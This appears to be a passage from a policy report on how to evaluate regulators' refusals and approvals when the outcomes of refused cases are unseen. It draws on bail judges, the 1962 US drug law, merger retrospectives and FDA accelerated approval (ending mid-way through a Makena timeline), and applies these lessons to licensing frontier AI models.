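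All these figures assume that cases are comparable and independent, but successive AI models are neither. Each generation can do things the last could not. Suppose each model is about 27% more likely to cause a disaster than the one before, so that the chance rises from 0.1% for the first model to 10% for the twentieth. There would still be about a 62% chance that none of the 20 caused a disaster, and the authority would then approve the next model with no disasters on its record.

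Models also share parts. A flaw in the model underlying Fable 5 would probably have been a flaw in Mythos 5 too. If 20 approvals cover only three model families, and the models in each family have the same flaws, the record is closer to three trials than to 20, and the upper bound rises from 14% to 63%. Recent approvals should also count for less, because attackers have had less time to find uses for those models. Near misses can add evidence when there are too few disasters to draw conclusions from.

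China has more cases than anyone else, with 988 filed services by June 2026. If none of them had caused a disaster, the upper bound on the disaster rate would be about 0.3%. But that figure would cover ordinary chatbots and image generators as well as frontier models, so it would be wrong to use it to estimate the risk of the next frontier model.

### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 fail to return. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict one did, the strict judge's 20 extra detentions prevented about eight failures to return and needlessly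 jailed about 12 people. Those 12 are an estimate of false refusals that requires both judges' records. The comparison provides no information about the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use this variation to test algorithms, with a method called contraction. They start with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, whose outcomes are known, and have the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. In the example, the algorithm would jail 20 of the 90. If six of the remaining 70 failed to return, the algorithm would have done better than the strict judge, who had ten failures at the same release rate. The method works even when judges act on unrecorded information, but it cannot evaluate any rule more lenient than the most lenient judge.

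With enough cases, such designs can reveal a lot. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated that 90% of the judges studied did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it.

AI licensing doesn't assign cases to officials at random. One Commerce Secretary signed all the export control decisions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and no other official decided similar cases. A reviewer might compare strict and lenient countries instead of strict and lenient judges, but developers choose where to launch, and harm crosses borders. A restriction in one country can also remove a model everywhere, as the June directive did. China's provincial offices look more promising, because they handle many filings and may differ in strictness. A reviewer would have to show that firms in, say, Beijing and Guangdong submit similar services, and would need data on refusals,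 which the regulator doesn't publish.

Fixed cut-offs allow another comparison. If every model above a certain test score needs approval, a reviewer can compare models just above the cut-off with models just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. This works only if the two groups are otherwise alike and developers cannot steer a model to the side they prefer. Classified thresholds, like those under the June executive order, help with the second condition because a developer cannot easily aim just below a threshold it doesn't know. However, few models will fall near the cut-off in any year, and the comparison cannot measure the effect of requiring approval for models far above it, where the worst risks probably lie.

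An authority could also obtain the missing outcomes by approving some borderline applications at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) contrasts this kind of exploration with methods that rely on existing records. The comparison would be valid only if officials followed the lottery and one model's release did not change the effects of another's. The second condition fails whenever a close rival is already on sale. Even if ten randomly approved models caused no disaster, the upper bound on the risk would still be 26%, and few governments could defend a lottery to the victims of a catastrophe. A lottery is easier to justify for access to a single model. When Commerce let roughly 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, it could have drawn the first 50 by lot and compared how many vulnerabilities each group repaired. Such a trial would show how much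 a delay harms defenders, though it would be far too small to measure the risk of a rare disaster.

If an authority has only its own records, a statistician can give more weight to the approved cases that most resemble the refused ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that this requires a record of everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and a real chance of approval for every kind of case. If officials saw information that is missing from the record, the data again yield only a range. A complete decision file makes the first condition more believable but doesn't help with the second.

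*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) argues that the second condition often fails, for instance because some offenders are ineligible for bail. Likewise, the most capable new models will often have no approved model similar enough to stand in for them. The paper proposes using expert agreement instead. If several decision-makers would consistently refuse a case, the analyst treats it as though the bad outcome had occurred. This works when the experts are right, but officials who share a mistaken belief would also agree, and the method would then confirm their mistake.

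None of these methods can give a useful estimate from a handful of model releases a year. Waiting could provide more cases, but the models change faster than the cases accumulate.

### Peltzman's estimate of the missing drugs

A reviewer can also estimate how many products are missing in total, without examining individual refusals. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, did this for the 1962 US drug law, which required firms to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. Firms introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a single formula not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

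To estimate how many new drugs would have appeared in the later years without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the figures for 1948–62. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. Projected forward, the equation gave about 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than actually appeared. He attributed the entire shortfall to the law.

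A shortfall in new drugs would be a benefit if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that the law had screened out bad drugs more than good ones. Expert committees in Illinois, which chose the drugs that public assistance would pay for, were about as likely to list a drug from before the law as one from after it. California's committees favoured the older ones. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same results. The evidence that fit this conclusion least well came from American Medical Association reviews, which he used to class 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, against 2 of 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman argued that patients had wasted little money on such drugs, and that sales of the ineffective ones fell as doctors gained experience.

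He estimated that reduced innovation led to $300–400 million a year in lost benefits and that the law's net effect was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, answered this criticism in testimony printed in the US Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974). He agreed that new drugs had become scarcer but said the decline had begun in the late 1950s, before the law, and had also occurred in England, France and Germany. By the FDA's ratings, the decline was mostly in drugs that offered little or no therapeutic gain, while more valuable drugs kept arriving at a roughly constant rate. Schmidt said that only one drug sold abroad but not in the United States, a treatment for a bone disease, was a breakthrough without an equally effective American alternative. He conceded that some others were more convenient or had a better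 balance of benefit and risk.

The early start of the decline is a weaker objection to Peltzman than it seems, because his equation already explained the fall before 1962 by market conditions and predicted a recovery that never came. That prediction is only as reliable as the equation, which was fitted to 15 annual observations. The decline abroad is a better objection, and Peltzman had some figures on it. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, so its rate relative to Britain's fell to 46% of the earlier level. His equation implied that the US rate fell to 34% of what it would have been without the 1962 law. The British comparison, a simple form of the difference-in-differences method that is the main tool of merger studies, therefore supports a large American effect, though a smaller one than his equation gave.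 Peltzman warned that Britain was an imperfect control, because British firms also sold in America and the US law may have discouraged their research too.

The two sides also measured value differently. Peltzman inferred a drug's worth mainly from what people bought, and Schmidt relied on ratings by the agency whose decisions were in dispute. Clinicians who didn't know when or where a drug had been approved would have been better judges than either buyers or the agency. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive found "no obvious way to decide who is right" about whether the FDA approved or rejected drugs too readily, and described how coldly policy experts received studies that tried to settle the question.

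Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* examines two occasions when the United States loosened its controls on medicines. Lower barriers for generic drugs from 2017 preceded more competition and lower prices, and he estimates that these gains outweighed some loss of innovation. He also estimates that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A sudden loosening is useful to a reviewer because products that the old rules would have held back reach the market, where their outcomes can be observed.

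A researcher who repeated Peltzman's study for AI would lack the 15 years of earlier data he had from a fairly stable industry. The number and quality of new models have been rising so fast that the projected shortfall would depend mostly on the curve the researcher chose. The study also left drug safety to a separate work, and Peltzman wrote that its method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. Unusually harmful models are the main reason to have a regulator in AI licensing, so even a reliable count of missing models would answer only part of the question.

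### Visible victims and official incentives

The victims of a bad drug are easy to identify, while economists needed equations to find the people who went without a drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an article on a website critical of the agency, describes television reporters filming a child made ill by a new drug, and the blame reaching the officials who approved it. People who die waiting for a drug seldom learn that it could have saved them. Peltzman suspected a similar incentive in hospitals, which were slow to buy new drugs, perhaps because mistakes at large institutions attract so much publicity.

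Unequal blame could greatly change an official's decisions. If a false approval is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the official should refuse a model when its chance of harm is above 1%. Suppose, though, that the official is ten times as likely to be blamed for a false approval as for a false refusal. An official who minimises expected blame, weighting each error by its harm, will then refuse when the chance is above about 0.1%. A model with a 0.5% chance of harm will stay off the market even though releasing it would serve the public interest, and the official will probably never hear a complaint from anyone the model would have helped.

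The 1974 hearings complicate this account. Eleven current and former FDA employees, most of them medical reviewers, testified under subpoena. According to Senator Edward Kennedy's summary, they said that superiors questioned their judgement only when they had disapproved a drug. Schmidt and his head of drug regulation, J. Richard Crout, denied treating approvals and refusals differently. But Crout acknowledged that companies had brought many refusals to the commissioner in the 1960s, and that a refusal letter was harder to write because the company could challenge it in law. He also said that no responsible manager wanted another thalidomide on his conscience. So fear of a scandal pushed officials towards refusal, while applicants with money and lawyers pushed them towards approval.

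The balance may differ again for AI. A refused frontier developer is a famous company with millions of customers, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 made headlines for weeks. Some false approvals could escape notice. Doctors can often trace an injury to a drug, but investigators of a cyberattack may never learn whether the attackers used a model, or which one. The usual claim that regulators see their false approvals and miss their false refusals holds best when the harm is spectacular and traceable and the refused applicant is obscure, as a small open-source developer is far more likely to be than Anthropic.

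### Applications withdrawn or never made

Crout told the senators that most new drug applications were eventually approved and few were permanently refused. If a drug was unsafe or ineffective, the company usually found out during clinical trials, under FDA supervision, and never applied to sell it. A reviewer who counted only formal refusals would have concluded that the agency stopped very few drugs.

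In the example with 100 applications, suppose another 30 developers gave up before applying. Between 4 and 54 of the 130 possible releases were then harmful (3% to 42%), and the public may have lost up to 50 harmless models instead of up to 20. The reviewer cannot blame the authority for all 30, since some of these developers would have run out of money or interest anyway. And when a developer abandons a dangerous model because it expects a refusal, that is the outcome the authority wants, but the authority's records won't show it.

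The cost of applying also determines who drops out. Gieringer (1985), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the cost of developing a new drug had risen to an estimated $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times its level in the early 1960s. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, named regulation as a major factor in the higher costs and risks, and found that drug innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms. If AI licensing had the same effect, the applications never filed would come disproportionately from small developers. Comparing the approval rates of large and small applicants would miss the problem, because the small developers who still applied would be unusually well funded.

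Informal powers leave even fewer traces. A developer may delay a launch after a phone call with the regulator, remove a useful ability before submitting a model for testing, or release it only in countries with less scrutiny. To tell these changes from ones the developer would have made anyway, a reviewer needs dated records of early contacts and withdrawn requests, and the developer's launch plans from before the first contact. Plans that a developer describes only afterwards are weaker evidence, because a developer that wants lighter regulation has reason to exaggerate what it gave up.

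## Retrospective studies of merger decisions

When two firms plan to merge, a competition authority can block the deal, clear it, or clear it on conditions such as the sale of a brand to a competitor. Competition authorities can check their past approvals more easily than most regulators can, because a merged firm usually goes on selling much the same products and economists can follow the prices. A merger retrospective compares those prices with an estimate of what they would have been without the merger. Researchers can often make this estimate for cleared mergers, but they still face the selective labels problem because they can't observe the effects of blocked ones.

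Some authorities do these studies themselves. The International Competition Network's *MWG Report Ex post Merger Evaluation 2022* (2023) describes how one authority reviewed several pharmacy purchases by the Goodlife chain that it had approved. The authority concluded that the purchases had not harmed competition, because new pharmacies could open easily and demand depended more on doctors' prescriptions than on price. When an authority finds in favour of its own decisions, outsiders need the underlying data to judge whether the review was fair.

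### Estimating what a merger did to prices

A researcher first chooses a cleared merger and collects the merging firms' prices from before and after it. The next step is to find a comparison group, meaning products or places with similar changes in costs and demand that the merger did not affect. The price change in the comparison group stands in for what would have happened to the merging firms' prices anyway. Subtracting it leaves the effect of the merger:

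effect = (ln P_M,after − ln P_M,before) − (ln P_C,after − ln P_C,before)

Here P_M is the merging firms' average price, P_C is the average price in the comparison group, and the logarithms (ln) turn the changes into approximate percentages. Economists call the method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from another.

Suppose two makers of pasta sauce merge and the price of their sauce rises from $4.00 to $4.48, or 12%. The price of sauce in the comparison group rises from $3.00 to $3.15, or 5%. Without the merger, the $4.00 sauce would presumably also have risen by 5%, to $4.20. The actual price is $0.28, or 6.7%, above that, so the merger accounts for a little more than half of the $0.48 increase.

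The calculation is easy, but finding a good comparison group is hard. In *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023) explain the problems with each of the usual choices. Their study covers 50 deals between US makers of groceries and other packaged goods from 2006 to 2017. They count each product market in which the two firms competed as a separate merger, for a total of 130.

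Competing brands in the same shops have similar costs and customers, but their makers react to the merger. When merging firms in the study raised prices by 10% or more, competitors raised theirs by 8.3% on average. If 3 points of the 5% increase in the sauce example were a reaction to the merger, the price without the merger would have been only $4.08 and the true effect would be 9.8%.

Researchers can instead compare against cities where the merging firms sell very little. But a merger that cuts a firm's costs nationwide may change prices in those cities too, and some competitors set one price for a whole region. The calculation would then subtract part of the merger's own effect. A merger of two national brands leaves no unaffected cities, and 40 of the 130 mergers dropped out when Bhattacharya and colleagues used this approach. Other researchers compare the merging firms with a different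 industry, as one study of the Maytag–Whirlpool merger did with other household appliances. The two industries have to face the same costs and demand without competing with each other.

For their main estimates, Bhattacharya and colleagues projected each brand's price trend from the two years before the merger, allowing for season and city, and measured how far actual prices departed from it over the next two years. They used no comparison group, so the estimates include the effects of anything else that changed prices at the same time. In the method's favour, prices did not drift away from the trend before the mergers and began to change soon after the deals closed.

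A study's findings also depend on how long it follows a merger. In the mergers that led to the largest price cuts, prices fell again about a year after completion, perhaps because firms need time to reduce their costs. Hospital mergers can take four or five years to have their full effect, because hospitals renegotiate their contracts with insurers at different times.

### The hospital merger project

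In the 1990s the US government kept losing hospital merger cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which share responsibility for mergers, had lost all seven hospital mergers they tried to block before closing in eight years, according to a 2002 speech by the FTC's chairman reported in CCBJ's *FTC Administrative Law Judge Strikes Down Consummated Hospital Merger Anticompetitive*. Judges often accepted that hospitals competed over a wide area, because some patients travelled far for treatment, and some judges doubted that a non-profit hospital would exploit its market power. These beliefs implied predictions about prices that the government could check by studying completed mergers.

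In 2002 the FTC set up the Hospital Merger Retrospectives Project and chose a handful of completed mergers to study. Two of them took place a month apart in the suburbs north of Chicago. On 1 January 2000 Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, which already owned two hospitals, bought nearby Highland Park Hospital. On 1 February two community hospitals in Waukegan merged to form Vista Health.

Haas-Wilson and Garmon (2011), in *Hospital Mergers and Competitive Effects*, used difference-in-differences to study the Evanston and Waukegan mergers, based on the prices insurers and patients paid for inpatient care. After the Evanston merger, prices rose much more at the merged hospitals than at other hospitals. The result held across data sources, control groups and ways of adjusting for how ill the patients were. They did not find the Waukegan merger anticompetitive, which makes the Evanston result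 more credible because it shows that the method does not find harm in every merger.

The FTC challenged the Evanston merger in 2004, four years after it closed. Evanston's main defence was that Highland Park had been bad at negotiating with insurers and had learned from the merger what its services were worth. The FTC's *In the Matter of Evanston Northwestern Healthcare Corporation* (2007) calls this "learning about demand". Difference-in-differences cannot rule it out, because the comparison hospitals had nothing similar to learn, so their prices would have risen less whether or not the defence was true.

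The FTC therefore needed other evidence, and it compared the hospitals' price levels with those of other hospitals. Its commissioners accepted that outdated contracts might justify some increase, but the new prices went well beyond what insurers considered reasonable, according to Mondaq's *Revised Remedy Orders Separate Contracting, Not Divestiture of Highland Park Hospital*. Fierce Healthcare's *FTC resolves high-profile IL hospital antitrust dispute* reported that some prices had risen by 50% or more, after many years of 4% to 6% increases at Highland Park. The judge who first heard the case also relied on the hospitals' own documents and on further price increases in 2002 and 2003, according to Mondaq's *ALJ Orders Divestiture of Highland Park Hospital*.

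A hospital can also charge more because its quality has improved, and the consultancy Economists Incorporated criticised the FTC's price studies for leaving out changes in quality. For the trial, the FTC separately analysed many measures of clinical quality at Highland Park and found little evidence that the merger had improved them.

The price evidence also helped define the market. If insurers could easily have sent patients to more distant hospitals, Evanston could not have sustained such large increases. The commissioners accepted a small local market partly for this reason. Because insurers had already paid the higher prices, the commissioners did not have to infer from patients' travel habits how insurers would respond to an increase.

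In October 2005, the judge ordered Evanston to sell Highland Park. The commissioners upheld the finding of harm in 2007 but ordered the hospitals to negotiate separately with insurers instead, because splitting them up after seven years would have been costly. By the time the review had shown that the merger was harmful, it was too late to undo it fully, and the review's main benefit was to later cases.

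The FTC later did much better in court. Lewis and Simowitz, in *Is The FTC Setting Its Sights On Consummated Hospital And Physician Mergers?*, count at least ten successful challenges to hospital and physician deals after Evanston and no defeats. They write that many people credit the retrospective for this record. Balan and Brand (2015), in *Simulating Hospital Merger Simulations*, report that the FTC acted against twelve mergers of healthcare providers from 2008 to early 2015, compared with one in the eight years before. They link the increase to fundamental changes in methods of analysis, including new ways of simulating hospital mergers.

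The two court records are not strictly comparable. The seven defeats came in attempts by two agencies to block hospital mergers before they closed, while the later count covers one agency and includes physicians. The FTC also chooses which cases to bring, and it may have become more selective. Even so, the project completed the full cycle of review, from finding failed predictions to changing methods. This took most of a decade, in an industry where a hospital was much the same business in 2007 as in 2000.

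### Strictness and error rates

The hospital project started with mergers that the FTC had reason to suspect. Researchers who want to know whether authorities are too lenient in general have to choose the mergers they study carefully.

In *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices*, Ashenfelter and Hosken (2010) deliberately chose five US consumer-product mergers that had gone through even though the public record suggested they were likely to cause problems. Using scanner data from shops, they found that prices rose somewhat after four of the mergers and that the fifth had little effect. They treat the results as an upper bound on the usual effect of a cleared merger. The results are also good evidence about deals near the limit of what the authorities would accept. In a later paper, Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg concluded that the merger policy proposed by Robert Bork, whose book *The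 Antitrust Paradox* influenced US enforcement, had been too permissive.

The economist John Kwoka combined many such studies in a 2015 book, *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, and found an average price increase of about 7.2%. He concluded that US authorities cleared far too many harmful mergers and accepted remedies that did not preserve competition. Vita and Osinski disagreed in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, arguing that his sample was too small and poorly put together. Both worked in the FTC's economics bureau, so they were defending their own agency, but this doesn't make their point about the sample wrong. Kwoka replied, and Vita answered him in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. Kwoka did not change his mind, and in *Reviving Merger Control* (2018) he called for seven substantive reforms.

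Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided hand-picking cases by including every deal worth more than $280 million in the industry they studied in which the two firms' products competed. Prices rose by only 1.5% on average, but a quarter of the mergers lowered prices by more than 2.3%, and another quarter raised them by more than 5.3%. The gap between the 1.5% average and Kwoka's 7.2% probably exists partly because economists prefer to study controversial mergers, though the industries also differ. Kwoka suggested that published studies might over-represent mergers that the authorities had nearly challenged. If so, his figure could be about right for borderline cases and much too high for the rest.

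A low average price change after cleared mergers does not show that an authority is strict. An authority that predicts prices perfectly might clear 100 mergers, of which 99 lower prices by 2% and one raises them by 10%. Prices fall on average, but the authority knowingly accepted a 10% increase. The economist Dennis Carlton made this argument in 2009. When predictions are imperfect, a single bad outcome might be a forecasting mistake, so a reviewer has to determine whether the authority accepted the price increase or failed to predict it.

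To do this, Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model of the authority's decision. It starts with the average price change m that it expects from mergers of a given type, based mainly on market concentration. It then investigates the merger and forms an estimate s, which may be wrong. Its final expectation is a weighted average of the two:

expected price change = m + k(s − m).

The weight k is larger when the investigation is more reliable, and the study's main estimates imply a k of about 0.66. The authority challenges the merger if the expected price change is above some threshold. Suppose m is 2% and the investigation points to a 10% increase. The authority then expects an increase of 2 + 0.66 × (10 − 2), or about 7.3%. The study's 2024 revision put the average threshold at 8.3% in its main version, so the authority would allow this merger, even though the estimated size of its forecasting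 errors implies about a 98% chance that prices would rise.

In the model, an error is clearing a merger that raises prices at all or blocking one that would lower them. At the estimated threshold, about three-fifths of cleared mergers raise prices. If the authority challenged every merger that it expected to raise prices even slightly, about a quarter of those it cleared would still raise prices because of forecasting mistakes. Most of the difference between the two figures therefore comes from the authority's tolerance of expected price increases, which better forecasts would not change. Officials may have good reasons for this tolerance, such as the cost of going to court and the risk of losing.

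In the same simulations, lowering the threshold to 5% would almost triple the number of challenges, but the authority would block hardly any more mergers that would have lowered prices. With a threshold of zero, the authority would challenge nearly two-thirds of all proposed mergers, and about 15% of those would have lowered prices. Being stricter would thus mainly increase staff time and legal costs, unless firms responded by proposing fewer mergers.

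The finding about blocked mergers has the weakest support. The data contain only ten challenges, and four of those mergers never happened, so their effects could not be observed. The model estimates the missing effects by assuming that price effects follow a bell curve. It also assumes that authorities are stricter with larger firms but that a merger's size does not itself affect prices. Bhattacharya and colleagues have since revised the threshold to between 4.8% and 6.3%, and the study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2026. Their main estimate from 2024 is well outside that range, so a reviewer should not rely heavily on any single figure.

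Price changes also don't measure all of the harm, because customers lose when a product disappears from their shop, even if the prices of the remaining products stay the same. After the average merger in the study, the quantity sold fell by about 2.5% and the number of brands on sale nationally fell by about 3%. Some merged firms also stopped supplying many of the shops that only the acquired firm had served.

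Alfano, Carnehl and Stahl (2026), in *A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Merger Evaluation*, propose a test that takes account of quality and product range. Under their theory of competition, a merger benefits consumers if and only if the merging firms' combined revenue rises relative to its level before the merger. Customers spend more with a firm when its products become better or cheaper, and less when it only raises prices. The method links the European Commission's merger decisions to company accounts. It uses synthetic difference-in-differences to estimate each pair's revenue without the merger from a weighted mix of other firms. Researchers could apply it to many more mergers because it does not need product prices. But accounts usually cover a whole company, so unrelated products could distort the result, and the test depends on the theory being correct.

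### Tests of merger simulations

A retrospective can also test the forecast behind a decision. Economists often forecast a merger's effect with a merger simulation. They use sales data to estimate how many customers switch between products when prices change, and work out each firm's costs by assuming it sets prices to maximise profit. Then they recalculate the prices as if both firms had one owner.

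To see why the prices change, suppose a sauce maker raises its price and sells 100 fewer jars, and 20 of those sales go to a rival brand that earns $1.50 a jar. If the two companies merge, the merged firm keeps that $30, which makes raising the price more attractive. The incentive is the same as if each jar of the first sauce cost 30 cents more to make. It disappears if the merger saves more than 30 cents a jar in real costs.

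Authorities also use simpler forecasts based on concentration. The standard index adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. Five equal firms with 20% each give an index of 2,000, and a merger of two of them raises it by 800 points to 2,800. Under the US guidelines of 2010, the authorities presumed that a merger was likely to increase market power if the index rose by more than 200 points to above 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered these thresholds to 100 and 1,800.

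Early tests of merger simulations relied on very few mergers. In *A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation*, Werden, Froeb and Scheffman (2004) cite a study by Craig Peters which found that simulations underpredicted the price increases after several airline mergers. They proposed that experts justify every important modelling choice or show how much the result depends on it. Such a record would also help a later reviewer identify which assumption caused a bad forecast.

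*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with actual prices after 101 mergers of packaged-goods makers. The predicted price changes were usually too large, the opposite of the airline result, but the simulations identified the mergers with large price changes better than concentration rules or simpler approximations did. Forecasts that are consistently too high can still rank mergers correctly, and an authority that knows about the bias can adjust its threshold.

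However, all 101 mergers went ahead. Officials may have cleared some of them because they knew of cost savings that the simulation left out, and in those cases the forecast would be too high. The same model might be more accurate for the mergers they blocked. An authority that corrected all its forecasts using only cleared mergers could therefore become too lenient.

Court cases are a good source of forecasts with known dates, because the government has to state its prediction in public. Bhattacharya and colleagues collected several. The Justice Department predicted that AT&T's purchase of Time Warner would add 27 cents a month to a typical cable bill, and that US Sugar's purchase of Imperial would raise the two firms' prices by 5.4% to 5.7%. The department lost both cases and the mergers went ahead, so economists can compare these forecasts with what happened. The department also predicted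 that a merger of GE's appliance business with Electrolux would raise the price of the firms' ranges by 5% to 11%, but economists cannot test that forecast because the companies abandoned the deal.

### Share prices and blocked mergers

Investors react to a merger when the firms announce it, before the authority decides. *The Political Economy of European Merger Control* (Duso, Neven and Röller, 2007) used the share prices of the merging firms' competitors to study cleared and blocked mergers together. If investors expect a merger to raise prices across the market, competitors' shares should rise, because they can charge more too. If investors expect the merged firm to offer lower prices or better products, competitors' shares should fall, because they will lose customers.

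Researchers first remove the part of the movement that has nothing to do with the merger. In the standard version, the remainder, or abnormal return, is

AR = R − (a + bR_m),

where R is the competitor's return on the day, R_m is the return of the whole stock market, and a and b describe how the share normally moves with the market. If the market rises by 1% and a share that usually moves with it rises by 3%, the abnormal return is 2%. Blocking a merger whose announcement pushed competitors' shares down would count as a false refusal, and clearing one that pushed them up would count as a false approval.

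Duso and colleagues applied this method to 167 mergers that the European Commission reviewed between 1990 and 2002, the year EU courts overturned three of its prohibitions. They then looked for political and institutional explanations for the decisions that conflicted with the stock market reaction, and concluded that protecting consumers could not alone explain the Commission's decisions.

The method is clever but can misread investors in several ways:

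- Competitors' shares may rise because investors expect another takeover and hope that one of them will be the next target.
- A merger can harm consumers by driving competitors out, for example by cutting them off from a supplier. Their shares would then fall, and the method would wrongly treat the merger as beneficial.
- The market in question may be only a small part of a large competitor's business, so that even a big effect is hard to see in its share price.
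- Investors anticipate the decision. If a merger would add 5% to a competitor's value but investors see an 80% chance that the authority will block it, the shares should rise by only 1%.
- Investors can simply be wrong, and they usually know less about the merger than the authority will after its investigation.

Duso, Gugler and Yurtoglu (2011), in *How Effective is European Merger Control?*, tried to account for anticipation by estimating which decision investors had expected. They compared investors' reactions to the merger announcement and to the decision. If investors had expected a merger to create market power and the Commission's decision prevented this, the gains from the announcement should disappear. Only prohibitions fully reversed the gains, while conditions attached to a clearance partly reversed them on average. This is evidence about conditional approvals, but it does not show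 that the prohibitions were right, because a prohibition would also reverse gains based on expected cost savings.

### Digital mergers and lost innovation

Price studies are of little use for services that people get free. When Facebook bought the photo app Instagram in 2012, users paid nothing before or after the merger. The merger may instead have harmed them by preventing Instagram from growing into a strong independent competitor. Instagram was a single case, so researchers have no comparison group to show how it would have developed on its own.

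In October 2018 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) commissioned the Italian consultancy Lear to review past decisions on digital mergers. Lear's report was *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets* (Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues, 2019). According to the CMA's *Assessment of merger control decisions in digital markets*, Lear had to examine whether four clearances had been reasonable on the evidence available at the time and, separately, how the markets had developed since. The report therefore combined process review with outcome review. The CMA probably found it easier to commission a critical report because its predecessors had made the decisions.

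Lear's review found gaps in the earlier analysis but no clear harm to competition and some significant benefits, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA invites views on digital mergers*. Instagram's success under Facebook is equally hard to interpret, because Facebook's money and technology may have made it possible, or Instagram might have done as well alone and forced Facebook to improve. The evidence on outcomes therefore did not show whether the clearances were right.

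The gaps in the analysis were a firmer basis for reform. An authority that looks mainly at current sales will see little competition between a large platform and an app with no revenue. Lear recommended investigating how a target could make money. This matters because nearly 60% of the firms that large digital companies buy are four years old or younger, and the prospects of such young firms are hard to judge from their accounts.

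Lear also wanted authorities to accept more uncertainty when they assess harm, according to Simmons & Simmons' *CMA publishes digital merger retrospective and calls for views* (2019). British law generally lets the CMA block a merger after an in-depth investigation only if it finds that harm is more likely than not. But if losing a future competitor would be nine times as bad as blocking a harmless deal, the threshold formula R / (A + R) implies blocking any merger with more than a 10% chance of that loss. Up to nine in ten of the blocked deals could then be harmless, and some of them would have given a small company the money to grow.

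When the CMA published Lear's report, it also asked for views on changing its 2010 merger guidelines. Its chief executive, Andrea Coscelli, said he wanted evolution, not revolution. The revised guidelines of March 2021 cover in more detail mergers that remove a future competitor or weaken the pressure to innovate. The CMA's *Appendix F* proposed a separate merger regime for the most powerful digital firms, citing Lear's report among several that had raised concerns about weak enforcement. Parliament later required those firms to report certain large acquisitions before completing them.

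## Follow-up studies and near-miss reports after approval

Economists can study a merger after it is approved because shops record prices anyway. Drug regulators often lack such data, because ordinary medical records rarely show whether a patient would have recovered without the drug. The FDA therefore approves some drugs on condition that the company produces the missing evidence later, and it tracks dangers that emerge once a drug is in use. Nuclear regulators have almost no serious accidents to study, so they examine smaller failures and estimate how close each came to a serious accident.

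### Accelerated approval

A company normally has to show that a drug benefits patients before it can sell it. For serious diseases that lack good treatments, the FDA can instead grant accelerated approval, which it created in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic. The company then has to show only an effect on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict the benefit. This measure may be a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage on a scan, or an intermediate outcome that matters mainly because of what it leads to.

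In return, the company has to complete a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit itself. If the trial fails to verify the benefit, the FDA can withdraw the approval through an expedited procedure. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, stresses that under the law the agency "may withdraw" the approval, so a failed trial does not by itself require withdrawal.

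An accelerated approval therefore includes a plan for its own review. The agency records what it has assumed, which study will test that assumption, and what can happen if the study fails. By contrast, when Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to be proactive and cooperative, but no published document specified a test whose failure would bring the controls back.

### Makena from approval to withdrawal

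Makena was a weekly hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 for women who were pregnant with one baby and had given birth too early in a previous single-baby pregnancy. The main evidence was a trial of 463 women run by a US government research network. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone*, a medical review, reports that 54.9% of the women on a placebo gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 36.3% of those on the drug.

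Delaying birth is meant to make babies healthier, but the trial gave weak evidence that it did. Although some complications became rarer, the trial did not show fewer deaths or an improvement in a combined index of newborn illness, which it was not designed to measure. The FDA judged that fewer premature births would probably mean healthier babies and required a second trial to check.

The second trial had the same design and enrolled 1,708 women, according to *Current Approaches to Risk Assessment and Prevention of Preterm Birth*. Its results came out in 2019 and showed no benefit. Births before 35 weeks, which Witten's report defines as premature for this trial, occurred in 11% of the women on Makena and 11.5% of those on a placebo. Serious illness or death among the newborns was slightly more common with the drug (5.6%) than with the placebo (5.0%), a difference small enough to be due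 to chance.

The Federal Register's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023) gives most of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena |
| 2019 | Results of the confirmatory trial |
| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal |
| 14 October 2020 | The company requests a hearing |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the request |
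| 17–19 October 2022 | Hearing |
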